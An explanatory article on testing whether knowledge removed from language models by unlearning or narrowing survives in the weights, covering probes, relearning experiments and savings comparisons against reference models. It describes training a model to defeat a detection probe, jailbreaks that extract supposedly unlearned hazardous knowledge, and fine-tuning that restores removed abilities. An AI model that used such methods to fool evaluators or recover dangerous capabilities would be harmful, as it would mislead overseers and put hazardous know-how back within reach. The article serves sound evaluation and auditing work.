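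Rupa and Andy tested removal in a very small model, with about 810,000 parameters, that had memorised nine secrets. Editing the weights that store the associations reduced the probability of the secrets from 97.8% to less than 0.01%, but a probe of the model's best layer still separated memorised material from controls with 100% accuracy. They also tried distillation from a "clean" model that had never memorised the secrets. The probability fell about as far, but the probe still scored 92.2%, compared with 66.1% in the clean model's best layer. The clean model's score shows how much of the probe's success does not depend on the secrets.

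In another test, a model of the same size held one secret, and an edit stopped it from producing the secret. The probe scored 100% on the edited model. A single training step on the secret brought it back, but fifty steps on ordinary text without the secret did not. Two weaknesses limit these results as evidence that the edit had only hidden the secret. As Rupa and Andy acknowledge, a probe is bound to score perfectly when a model holds only one secret. They also didn't run the same relearning test on a model that had never seen the secret, so one step might have been enough to teach it afresh.

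*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why answers can disappear long before the knowledge behind them. The researchers trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules (half, in the main experiment). The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in the text they generated, but they could still interpret those rules in a text and use them to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

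The proposed reason is that fine-tuning pushes the outputs steadily in one direction, while the representations of deleted rules change only through random noise in the updates. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, then after *t* steps:

- steady change grows in proportion to η*t*
- random change grows in proportion to η√*t*, because random steps partly cancel out

The number of steps needed for a given change is therefore proportional to 1/η for the outputs and 1/η² for the representations. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression should take 10 times as many steps and the loss of representations 100 times as many. Experiments at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten fitted this pattern.

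Luo and colleagues found something similar in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before 100 steps of fine-tuning, the model had almost stopped writing in French, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after about 100 steps. Until then, adding French back to the training data restored the model's French immediately; afterwards, the model relearned it much less readily. Results were similar for English and Turkish. In two existing code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the two stages were distinct only in limited cases, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to larger models.

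If the pattern holds, a developer who fine-tunes a general model on Python and stops when its chemistry score reaches 25% has probably stopped too early. Much longer training might also remove the underlying knowledge. However, some developers protect the abilities they want to keep by adding a penalty that holds the weights close to their original values. In the artificial grammar, such a penalty delayed or prevented the loss of the deleted rules' representations.

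### When a probe finds nothing

Because activations depend on the prompt, a probe can miss knowledge that the prompt doesn't bring out. Deeb and Roger (2024) argue in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes are not powerful enough to detect everything in the weights. Their example is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a method that disturbs the model's activations on hazardous prompts. Probes do not reach high accuracy on models unlearned with RMU, yet jailbreaks can still extract hazardous knowledge from these models. Deeb and Roger therefore used a relearning test instead.

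In *Physics of Language Models*, a controlled study, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) show how a model can memorise facts in a form that a probe may fail to detect. They invented 100,000 people and trained models on short biographies giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. When each person had only one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models learned the text almost perfectly. They then trained nearly linear probes to predict each fact from the model's activations at different points in the biography. For the employer's name, accuracy was about 2%, close to guessing, until the token just before the name, where it rose to almost 100%.

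The model had linked the employer to the whole preceding text rather than to the person, so a tester who gave it only a person's name and probed for the employer would have found nothing. After fine-tuning on questions and answers about half of the people, its accuracy on the other half was only 9.7%. When each person instead had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%, and probes could read nearly every fact from the first point tested.

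Whether the 2% should count as a false negative depends on how the model is used. Someone asking this model questions would get little from it, and a developer could fairly say it lacks useful knowledge of the people. But it could recite a biography if given the opening words. If the memorised text were a recipe for a poison, reciting it would be enough to do harm.

A probe can also fail because the model stored the knowledge differently from how it stored the probe's training examples. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned a model until it could recite a new secret, then applied a probe trained on passages the model had memorised during pretraining. The probe scored 50% in nearly every layer. A tester therefore needs a positive control, a model known to have the ability. The original general model can be this control, as it is for test questions.

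A developer could train a model to defeat the probe. Rupa and Andy did so with the method their paper is named after, which makes memorised and ordinary text look alike along the direction that the probe uses. In one model, the probe's accuracy in the last layer fell to 18.9%, but reversing its answers would make it right 81.1% of the time, so the low score is not evidence of thorough erasure. The tester should therefore report whichever is larger, the accuracy or 100% minus the accuracy. Taking the larger figure raises the score expected by chance, to 65.6% on average with seven passages, so the tester should compare the result with the score on shuffled labels rather than with 50%.

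A stronger version of the method reduced a linear probe's performance to about chance in the middle layers, even with the correction. A non-linear classifier still reached 78.9% there, and the signal returned in the last layer. Testers should use several kinds of classifier and not tell the developer in advance which ones.

### Why a positive result counts for more

Good controls can make false positives rare, but they do much less to prevent false negatives. Suppose a probe gives a positive result for 5% of models without chemistry knowledge and 60% of models with it. If the tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the narrowed model has the knowledge, a positive result raises that probability to 92%, while a negative result lowers it only to 30%.

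The imbalance between positive and negative results is greater because the claim being tested is so broad. As with test questions, one convincing positive result refutes the claim that the weights hold nothing outside Python, while a negative result is evidence only about the subject probed.

A positive result still doesn't prove that the model has useful ability. Telling true statements from false ones is much easier than planning a chemical synthesis, and Rupa and Andy's probe could detect memorisation without recovering any of the memorised text. Some chemistry is also part of ordinary English, so a Python model that understands requests in English may represent the fact that acid burns skin without being able to do a chemist's work. The tester should write statements at the level of knowledge that the developer says is missing, and compare the result with that of a model that never learned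 the subject.

Someone with the weights could use a successful probe directly to answer multiple-choice chemistry questions with four options. To get an explanation or a procedure, they would need the model itself to write it, and a probe can't show how much fine-tuning that would take.

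## How is a relearning test run, and what have such tests found?

In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the narrowed model on part of a removed ability and measure how much of the rest comes back. If the model can then answer questions about facts that the fine-tuning data neither stated nor implied, it had almost certainly kept those facts. The test gets the answers from the model itself, whereas a probe can only detect signs of such knowledge.

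For the Python model, the tester could proceed as follows:

1. Collect chemistry questions that the original general model answers well.
2. Split them into a training part and a held-out part, and check that nobody could work out the held-out answers from the training ones.
3. Score the narrowed model on the held-out questions.
4. Fine-tune it on the training questions, pausing at intervals to score it on the held-out ones again.
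5. Repeat with other splits and learning rates, and plot the held-out score against the number of training steps.
6. Give the original model the same fine-tuning, to find the highest score the narrowed model could be expected to reach.

The table gives invented results for two narrowed models. The original model scores 60% on the held-out questions.

| Training steps | Training questions (both models) | Held-out questions, model A | Held-out questions, model B |
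|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 50 | 70% | 48% | 26% |
| 200 | 98% | 57% | 27% |
| 800 | 100% | 58% | 27% |

The scores on the training questions are uninformative because almost any working model can memorise a few hundred answers. Model A kept most of its chemistry knowledge. Model B may have lost its knowledge, or may still have it in a form that this training did not recover.

The tester needs to measure recovery throughout retraining because it doesn't always increase with more training. In one experiment in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), recovery declined after about 40 steps, so a single measurement at the end would have understated the peak.

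### Keeping the answers out of the training data

Training questions about atomic masses would let a model calculate the molar mass of salt without having kept it. Deeb and Roger designed their 2024 test to rule out this kind of inference. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 (which is correct) or 1949. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the resulting weights give no clue to which answer was true:

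I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the true answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Deeb and Roger estimate it from accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining. High accuracy means the weights still held the information after unlearning. Accuracy near chance suggests they held little, although a better attack might recover more.

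Deeb and Roger built four sets of multiple-choice questions. The first is about the years of twentieth-century events, and the second consists of MMLU exam questions grouped into categories with little in common. The third comes from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Many WMDP questions overlap or depend on a shared skill, so Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of 3,260. The last set is about invented people with randomly assigned birth years, so knowing one birth year doesn't help in guessing another.

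For each test, they trained on 628 questions and held out 157. They mostly used Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that unlearning had to affect more than one format. They tried six learning rates, with up to six passes through the data, and reported the highest held-out accuracy. Their measure of success was:

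recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The rate was at least 88% for all three main unlearning methods, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The methods were RMU, reversing the usual training objective on the unwanted facts, and training the model on wrong answers. These results date from October 2024 and cover the methods of that time.

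The formula doesn't correct for guessing, so a tester should subtract the chance score from both accuracies before dividing. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions and the retrained one scores 70%, the recovery rate is 88% without this correction and 82% with it. A model that only guesses would have an uncorrected recovery rate of 31%.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the training questions did not reveal the answers to the held-out ones. They retrained a model that had never seen the invented birthdays in the same way, and its best held-out score was 31.2%. Part of the gap between this and the 25% expected from guessing may come from picking the best of many attempts. The score is still far below what the unlearned models reached.

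As a positive control, they built a model that certainly held hidden facts. They taught it the birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, then froze the first half and ran the unlearning on the second, so the first half kept whatever it had learned. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays was 32% after unlearning and 92% after retraining. They also tested a model whose developers had tried to make it resist harmful fine-tuning, and recovered as much from it as from the original.

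This design could still miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on some facts might not release the others. The test also doesn't work for skills, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. A model trained to balance half of the chemical equations in a set will get better at balancing the rest even if it had kept no chemistry. To test for a skill, the tester has to compare the model's learning speed with that of a reference model that was never taught the skill.

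### Training on the removed items

The simplest relearning test, and often the fastest, is to train the model on the removed material itself. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared this with training on other data. The researchers made 100 successive requests to remove scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on the removed text fell from 78.9% to zero. They then fine-tuned it on different kinds and amounts of data, with the following results.

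| Training data, as a share of the size of the removed set | Removed text | Retained text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The 79.2% is weak evidence that the model had kept anything, because the fine-tuning covered all the text on which Xu and colleagues then scored it. In some of their other runs, relearning raised accuracy above its original level, to as much as 83.8%. They suggest that unlearning can reorganise a model's representations usefully. A simpler explanation is that the model had just been trained on the text used to test it. Training on the removed items is better suited to measuring how hard a capability is to recover, since someone who wants a chemistry model will use whatever chemistry data they can find.

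The result with 10% of the removed text is more informative, because the fine-tuning data left out nine-tenths of the test text. However, unlearning had also ruined the model's general ability. In a similar run at a slightly lower learning rate, its score on arithmetic word problems fell from 39.6% to zero and returned to 39.9% after relearning. Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore have come from renewed general skill at predicting abstracts and code.

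That damage also matters for the paper's comparison between fine-tuning and prompting. Xu and colleagues tried several ways to recover the removed text from the same Yi-6B model:

| Attempt | Accuracy on the removed text |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00% |
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 0.00% |
| Five examples from the removed set in the prompt | 0.01% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.03% |
| A jailbreak | 0.03% |
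| Fine-tuning | 78.21% |

A tester who had tried only prompts would have concluded that the text was gone. But no prompt is likely to get good answers from a model that can hardly produce text. The experiment shows that prompting can fail badly on a broken model, but it is weaker evidence about a narrowed model that still works. The Python model can read a request and write a program, so worked examples in the prompt are still worth trying before fine-tuning, which takes more resources.

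Fine-tuning also has limits. When Xu and colleagues made a model unlearn the same text at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, five times higher, relearning brought accuracy back to only 2.1%. Accuracy on retained text stayed at 1.8%, so the unlearning had destroyed the model as a whole, and a developer could not sell it as a narrow model.

### Training on other items from the same domain

 

Deeb and Roger ran a test of this kind, and Hu and colleagues ran a similar one with the Harry Potter novels. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on text from and about the books, unlearned that text, and then retrained the model on some of the same material, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the retrained model answered "Hermione Granger". After light unlearning,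 retraining recovered the missing name in more than 70% of cases, and the success rate fell as the unlearning went further.

A smaller experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests why this works. They trained a model to memorise lists of common names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared as a pair, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". Seventeen steps of retraining brought "Mark" back in every test when the original lists had contained the pair seven times, but "Mark" never came back when they had contained it only once. Retraining on one item seems to revive others that the model had strongly associated with it, so it could fail to reveal an isolated fact that the model still holds.

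For the Python model, the tester should therefore hold out facts that are related to the training facts but impossible to infer from them. The melting points of two common solvents might work, if they don't follow an obvious trend.

### Training on loosely related text

Someone trying to restore a dangerous ability may lack the removed material but have plenty of harmless text on the same subject. Hu and colleagues took 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on their subjects, and had a language model write general paragraphs from those articles. They checked that the paragraphs contained no direct answers to the test questions. Fine-tuning one unlearned model on this text raised its average score on 70 questions from 1.27 to 6.2 on a scale of 1 to 10.

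This result is weaker evidence of residual capability than a recovered birthday. First, a text can help a model infer an answer without containing that answer. Second, another language model scored the answers and gave higher marks to more relevant ones, so a fluent answer on the right subject might do well even if it was wrong. The result still matters for judging how easily someone could recover the capability, because anyone can collect public articles.

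Hu and colleagues also varied how closely the training text resembled the lists of names. The figures show how often each kind of text brought back the missing name:

- English text ending in "Anthony": 100%
- English female names: 20%
- Japanese text ending in "Anthony": 9%
- gibberish: 9%
- no retraining: 0%

The Japanese text contained the crucial cue but worked no better than gibberish, so the form of the training text may matter as much as its subject. Xu and colleagues cite other work suggesting that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. This fits the finding in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that unlearning had mostly suppressed the wording of answers. A tester should therefore try related text in several formats, including the question-and-answer format of the final test.

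### Training on retained or unrelated data

If a removed ability returns after training on unrelated data, that training can't have taught it. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained small image classifiers on 50,000 images in ten classes, then used various methods to make them unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on the retained images alone, and for several unlearning methods, accuracy on the unlearned pictures rose to nearly 100%.

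Because the networks were small, Siddiqui and colleagues could also train one from scratch without the 500 pictures. Its accuracy on those pictures started a little below 50% and hardly changed after the same fine-tuning. Since fine-tuning on the retained pictures did not teach this network to recognise the missing ones, the unlearned networks' recovery must have come from what they had kept.

The test needed unusual pictures because a network can recognise a typical aeroplane from its resemblance to other aeroplanes, even if it never trained on that picture. With typical pictures, the network trained from scratch scored almost perfectly, so there was no lost accuracy to recover. A chemistry test has the same problem if its questions are easy to answer from general knowledge.

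Something similar can happen in language models. A small study posted on an online forum used six published versions of Llama 3 8B from which various methods had removed hazardous biology knowledge. The researcher fine-tuned each version on arithmetic word problems, then tested it on the WMDP biology questions. The version unlearned with RMU rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.3 points, so a general recovery in ability doesn't explain the gain. In another version, the biology score rose by 28 points and the MMLU score by 30, so the fine-tuning may have only repaired general damage to the model. Testers should always measure general ability alongside the removed capability to help distinguish these cases.

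For the Python model, the retained data is Python code. If training on more Python restored its chemistry ability, an ordinary customer who adapted the model to a company's software could accidentally undo the narrowing, and the developer's claim would fail.

A negative result with retained or unrelated data is much less informative. One method Xu and colleagues tested lowered accuracy on the removed text from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated data then raised it only to 31.5%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and "seemingly" is important because they ran these tests only with retained and unrelated data. In their main experiments, training on as little as 10% of the removed text was enough to restore performance.

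### A method that resisted relearning

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, report much less recovery. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the unwanted knowledge while keeping its output probabilities on other questions close to the original. They tested it on 100 questions about five little-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Iceland and Britain. Llama 3.2 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, answered 76% correctly before unlearning and none afterwards.

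Singh and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned model on two of the topics and tested it on the other three, which had 60 questions. It answered 3 of the 60 correctly after 200 steps and 9 after 1,000. At the original model's rate, it would have answered about 46 correctly. In another test, they unlearned one topic of 20 questions and retrained the model on 2, 5 or 10 of them, which brought back at most one of the remaining answers.

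The low recovery could come from the test's design rather than real removal. Training on the Cod Wars might do little to recover facts about the eruption of Krakatoa, particularly because Singh and colleagues chose topics with few connections to the rest of the training data. But Deeb and Roger also separated some of their questions by category, and still got a recovery rate of at least 88%. The test within a single topic also counts against this explanation, although it used only 10 training questions, compared with Deeb and Roger's 628.

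The best evidence that recovery depends on the unlearning method comes from testing JensUn and rival methods on the same questions. After fine-tuning on unrelated or retained data, two rivals' scores returned to between 40% and 53%, so the questions and marking could detect recovery. JensUn reached only 3% after fine-tuning on unrelated data. After fine-tuning on retained data, it reached 23% with 200 steps of unlearning but only 3% with 400. This fits the finding by Luo and colleagues that longer training can erode representations that brief training leaves intact. Doubling the unlearning did not give the two rivals the same protection.

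Singh and colleagues can run JensUn for longer without ruining the model, partly because it changes the model gently at first and so does less damage to its other abilities. Most methods that train towards a fixed reply use a loss whose push on the outputs is strongest when the reply is still unlikely. If *q* is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the reply "No idea", the size of that push is 2(1 − *q*) for those methods and *q*(1 − *q*) log((1 + *q*)/*q*) for JensUn. When *q* is 0.001, these are about 2 and 0.007.

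It is harder to say whether the facts are gone. Siddiqui and colleagues found that image classifiers resisted relearning better when unlearning had moved their weights further from the original values. Singh and colleagues argue that their loss makes smaller changes to the model, so the model's resistance to relearning doesn't obviously fit that pattern. Xu and colleagues instead measured how far unlearning had shifted the activations, and found that larger shifts predicted poorer recovery within a given model. Their figures don't provide a threshold that works across models, though, because one version of Qwen3-14B recovered after a shift of 40 on their scale, while a version of Llama 3 8B did not recover after a shift of 34.

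JensUn probably removes or buries knowledge more thoroughly than the methods Singh and colleagues compared it with. A tester would need several hundred training questions, a positive control model with the same facts deliberately hidden, and a model that had never learned them to tell whether the knowledge was removed or buried. Other methods may also resist relearning. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Spectral Unlearning* that there is less recovery when unlearning updates the entries of each weight matrix jointly.

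### How to score recovered answers

A higher multiple-choice score doesn't always mean that useful knowledge has returned. In another part of the forum study, the researcher raised the biology scores of two unlearned models by removing a direction from their activations, then read the text the models generated for questions whose answers had changed. Only 40% of the recovered answers from one model and 47% from the other came with reasoning that supported the correct option. In the rest, the text contradicted the chosen option, failed to support it, or made no sense.

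Even among questions that the two models had answered correctly throughout, only 60% to 63% of the answers looked genuine, so much of the incoherence came from the unlearning and did not indicate false recovery. The samples were small, which makes the percentages too uncertain to use as a general correction, but they are a good reason to read the answers. A still smaller check after fine-tuning found a similar pattern.

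Hu and colleagues met the same problem with a model unlearned by RMU. Relearning easily restored its multiple-choice score but did not get it to complete sentences with the removed knowledge. The failure to complete sentences matters more to someone who wants a set of instructions, but the multiple-choice result is still evidence that the weights hold information.

Free-form answers need careful marking. Many studies use ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. It can give a low score to a correct answer that is worded differently and a high score to a wrong one that copies most of the reference. Singh and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed poorly with human judgements on 360 answers. Answer matching by a language model agreed with people much better. The tester should still have people check a sample of the marking model's decisions, especially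 when the answers are technical.

Singh and colleagues also ask each question in many ways. For their history questions, they used 15 paraphrases, each with and without other worked examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model got every version wrong. This makes the 9 out of 60 more impressive, because one correct reply was enough to count.

The same rule can exaggerate recovery when answers are easy to guess. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of a correct guess, a model has a 45% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts. Singh and colleagues reduce this risk by asking for specific dates, names and places. For chemistry questions with short or common answers, the tester should also report the average over all versions and apply the same rule to a model that was never taught the subject.

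For the Python model, the strictest useful score would count a chemistry answer as recovered only if the model gave it without seeing any options, a marker judged it correct against a reference, and any explanation supported it. The tester could then plot this score and the multiple-choice score on the same graph as relearning proceeds. If only the multiple-choice score rose, the model would still have some chemistry knowledge, but a user could not yet make much use of it.

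## What should relearning speed be compared with?

A narrowed model can relearn a removed ability quickly for two reasons. It may have kept the ability, so that fine-tuning only has to bring it back out. Or it may have lost the ability entirely but learn quickly because it can already read English, do arithmetic and follow an explanation. Suppose the Python model returns to its original 60% in chemistry after training on 2 million tokens of chemistry text. That is little training, which matters to anyone worried about misuse, but it isn't enough to establish whether any chemistry had stayed in the weights.

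Deeb and Roger's test of isolated facts can't determine whether a narrowed model retains chemistry ability, because much of chemistry is skill. The tester needs to compare how quickly the narrowed model relearns chemistry with how quickly a reference model learns it for the first time.

### The savings measure

Psychologists have used relearning to detect hidden memories since Hermann Ebbinghaus published his experiments in 1885. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, credit him with first describing the savings effect: people relearn material they appear to have forgotten faster than they learned it the first time. As a formula:

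savings = (cost of first learning − cost of relearning) / cost of first learning

Someone who needs 30 readings to memorise a list of words and 18 to memorise it again a year later has savings of 40%, even if they couldn't recall any of the words before the second attempt.

This works for an adult, whose general ability to learn is much the same on both occasions. A language model starts pretraining as a network of random weights, and by the time anyone fine-tunes it, it has read more than a person could in a lifetime. The cost of first learning is usually unknown as well, because the model picked up its chemistry alongside everything else. The tester therefore puts the reference model's cost in its place:

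savings = 1 − (narrowed model's cost / reference model's cost)

What the savings mean now depends on which reference model the tester chose.

### What general training contributes

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much pretraining on one kind of material helps a model learn another. They trained some models on Python code from random weights, and others on English text and then Python. They then calculated how much more Python a model of the same size trained from scratch would have needed to predict Python as well as each pretrained model did. They call this additional amount the effective data transferred.

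In their worked example, a model with 40 million parameters was trained on 300,000 characters of Python after its English pretraining. The effective data transferred was about 1,000 times that, or 300 million characters. The pretraining text came from web pages, books and Wikipedia, so most of this advantage presumably came from things other than Python. A tester who compared such a model only with a randomly initialized network might wrongly conclude that it had once known Python.

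When fine-tuning data is scarce, a simple formula fits the results:

*D*ₜ = *k* × *D*ᶠ^α × *N*^β

Here *D*ₜ is the effective data transferred, *D*ᶠ is the amount of fine-tuning data, *N* is the number of parameters (excluding those that encode tokens and their positions), and *k* is a constant. For the step from English to Python, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. A model ten times larger therefore gets about 2.4 times as much out of its pretraining, so a reference model should be the same size as the narrowed one. Ten times more fine-tuning data raises *D*ₜ only 1.5 times, so the advantage from pretraining shrinks relative to the amount of fine-tuning data as training goes on. The ratio between the curves may be very different at 40% in chemistry than at 60%, so a tester should fix the level in advance or report several.

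Related material helps more than unrelated material. Hernandez and colleagues also pretrained models on an equal mix of English and code in other programming languages, which raised the effective data transferred about tenfold for models that had seen no Python. For chemistry, the related material would be physics, cookery and medicine. With plentiful data, pretraining could even do harm, which Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. Models with 1 million parameters ended up better at Python when they started from random weights than from English pretraining. The study covered transfer only to Python and used training settings meant for other purposes, so the exponents may not carry over to chemistry.

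### Three reference models

A network of the same design with random weights takes no work to build. Comparing a narrowed model with it tests whether restoring chemistry takes as much training as teaching it to an untrained network. Almost any model that reads English would need less. Training the random network may take a long time, and if it sees only chemistry it may never reach 60%, because textbooks are written for people who already know the language. It is mainly useful as a common baseline for comparing other models.

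To test whether the weights still hold chemistry knowledge, the tester needs to compare the narrowed model with a general model that was never trained on chemistry. If the narrowed model learns chemistry faster, it probably retained some chemistry knowledge. This reference is by far the most expensive because it requires repeating the original pretraining with the chemistry filtered out, and usually only the developer has the data to do that. A developer who plans ahead could train the filtered model alongside the general one, or train smaller pairs of models and extrapolate, although the extrapolation would need testing.

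Testing the claim that the narrowed model is as hard to extend as one that was always narrow requires a reference model trained only on the permitted task, here Python. If the claim is true, the two models should need about the same amount of chemistry text to learn chemistry. The reference model needs its own pretraining run, but on only one kind of data. Making it good enough to serve as a comparison is difficult. When Sasaki and colleagues tried something similar with medicine, the models never acquired basic language. The English comments and documentation in Python files may help, but a reference model that can barely program would learn chemistry slowly for reasons unrelated to narrowness. The tester should therefore report both models' Python scores alongside the amount of chemistry text each needed.

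### Splitting the gap in two

Suppose the tester builds all three and trains each of them on chemistry until it scores 60%. These costs are invented.

| Model | Chemistry text needed | Compared with the narrowed model |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 2,000 million tokens | 1,000 times |
| Trained only on Python | 500 million tokens | 250 times |
| General, never taught chemistry | 20 million tokens | 10 times |
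| Narrowed to Python | 2 million tokens | – |

The narrowed model learns chemistry 250 times more cheaply than the Python-only model. The general model that never learned chemistry lies between them, so the tester can split the gap:

500 / 2 = (500 / 20) × (20 / 2)

250 = 25 × 10

The factor of 25 comes from general training, and the narrowed model would have that advantage even if no chemistry had survived. The factor of 10 comes from having once learned chemistry. Comparing the narrowed model only with the Python-only model would have combined the two factors and greatly overstated how much chemistry survived narrowing.

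Ratios are easier to read here than savings. Compared with the random network, the narrowed model's savings are 99.9% and the never-taught general model's are 99%. These figures look almost the same, but the never-taught model needs ten times as much chemistry text as the narrowed one.

In this example the developer is wrong about both what the weights retain and how much training it would take to add chemistry. If the narrowed model had needed 20 million tokens, the test would have shown no sign of retained chemistry, but anyone could still have added chemistry with one twenty-fifth of the tokens that an always-narrow model would need. Only a figure near 500 million would support both claims. How far below 500 million a regulator should accept is a policy question.

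A result of 100 million would mean that the narrowed model learns chemistry more slowly than a general model that was never taught it, which would suggest that narrowing had damaged its ability to learn. Such damage can hide retained knowledge. If narrowing makes a model learn everything five times more slowly, a tenfold advantage from retained chemistry will look like a twofold one. To correct for this, the tester could put the never-taught general model through the same narrowing procedure before using it as the reference.

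### A forgotten language

Plantinga and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind to study people who are adopted abroad as small children and lose their first language. They trained one set of speech recognition models, each with 109 million parameters, on German for 8,400 updates and then switched abruptly to French. After 4,000 updates in French, the models' accuracy at predicting the next piece of German text had fallen to 25.9%. A model given scrambled audio scored 25.4%, so they had in effect stopped understanding spoken German.

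After much longer training in French, the researchers taught these models German again and counted the updates until accuracy reached 70%. The models needed 14.3% fewer updates than models that had only ever learned French, and 12.8% fewer than models that had learned English before French. The second comparison is more useful because the English-first models had the same kind of history, including an early switch of language, except that they had never learned German.

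The overall advantage ratio of 1.17 is the product of about 1.02 for having learned some other language first and 1.15 for having learned German, so nearly all of the advantage was specific to the forgotten language. English and German are related, so a more distant control language might have given a slightly different split.

Plantinga and colleagues also swapped layers between the German-first models and the French-only ones. Swapping the earliest layers, which process sound before the model separates it into speech sounds, reduced the German-first models' advantage the most. This is better evidence of retained knowledge than speed alone, because it links the advantage to a particular part of the network.

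The effect was small, and a tester who ran each model once could easily have missed it. Plantinga and colleagues trained at least three of each kind with different starting weights. The German had also faded through disuse after a fairly short exposure, whereas narrowing deliberately removes abilities that a model has had for most of its training. The size of the saving is therefore a poor guide to what a tester would find in a narrowed language model, but the controls are worth copying.

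### Skills the model was never taught

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, preprint, November 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of how fast a model can learn something that was never part of its training. In the main experiments, models learned chess by predicting the next move in recorded games. On about 7% of boards, the player to move is in check and must get out of it. Marosi and Antal left those moves in the games that the models read, but gave the models no training signal for predicting them. Later they switched the signal on and counted the tokens each model needed before it put 60% of its probability on legal moves in these positions.

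The tests used models with 9.7 to 431 million parameters that had never been taught the skill. At the most advanced point of each training run, the models needed at most 0.10% to 0.78% of the tokens that a random network of the same size needed to learn it, or roughly 130 to 1,000 times fewer.

Those percentages leave out 50 warm-up steps. The saved models contained only weights, so the researchers first had to rebuild some running averages that the training algorithm uses, then gradually raise the learning rate. The warm-up contained none of the withheld training signal, but counting it raises the range to between 3.1% and 7.5%. The lower range is the right measure of how much chemistry text a relearner must collect. The higher range is closer for computation, which relearning reduces by a factor of only about 13 to 32.

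Marosi and Antal then tested whether the trained models could quickly learn any rule about check or had an advantage only on the real one. They made a control rule by replacing each correct move with a different one, according to a fixed scheme. Models starting from random weights needed almost exactly the same number of tokens to learn either rule, but the trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many for the control rule as for the real one.

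One model with 9.7 million parameters learned the real rule with 0.79% of the tokens needed from scratch, about 127 times fewer. It needed 12.7 times as many tokens for the control rule as for the real one. So of this speedup, about a factor of 10 came from general skill at learning such rules, and about a factor of 13 from a head start on the real rule. The second factor may be somewhat too large, because the control rule contradicts what the model already knows about how chess pieces move, and the model may have had to overcome that first.

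The head start came from the rest of the training data. In a further experiment, the models trained only on games without any checks. When the choice was limited to legal replies, they picked the human player's move at the first check in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models. The models trained without checks still put about half their probability on illegal moves. They had learned which replies are sensible and had little left to learn beyond the rule that a check must be answered.

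A tester could make a control rule for chemistry by scrambling a textbook, such as by swapping the names of the elements according to a fixed scheme. If the Python model learned real chemistry much faster than the scrambled version, it would have a head start in chemistry specifically. This test takes few resources because it doesn't need a reference model. But it can't show that the model was ever taught chemistry, since the chess models had a head start on a skill they had never been taught.

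### Never taught and no longer shown

To test how much earlier training matters, Marosi and Antal took chess models that had learned to respond to check and removed the skill. They continued training without the signal for a short or a long time, reversed the training objective on responses to check, or disturbed the model's activations when it was in check, as RMU does. They then switched the signal back on and compared these models with never-taught ones, counting tokens for each pair from the same probability of a legal move. The never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens.

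This is the closest measurement to the factor of 10 in the chemistry example. Both models in each pair had made about the same general progress and started from about the same score, so the difference reflects what remained after the removal. Marosi and Antal cite two other studies, by Rathi and Radford and by Lee and colleagues, that report fast relearning after unlearning.

The gap was even clearer when they trained the models only on chess positions without check. Of the probability that the models with the reversed objective gave to either legal escapes or moves that left the king in danger, 81% to 91% was again on legal escapes within 12 steps. In the never-taught models, that share changed by less than 3 percentage points. Siddiqui and colleagues saw the same contrast in their image classifiers.

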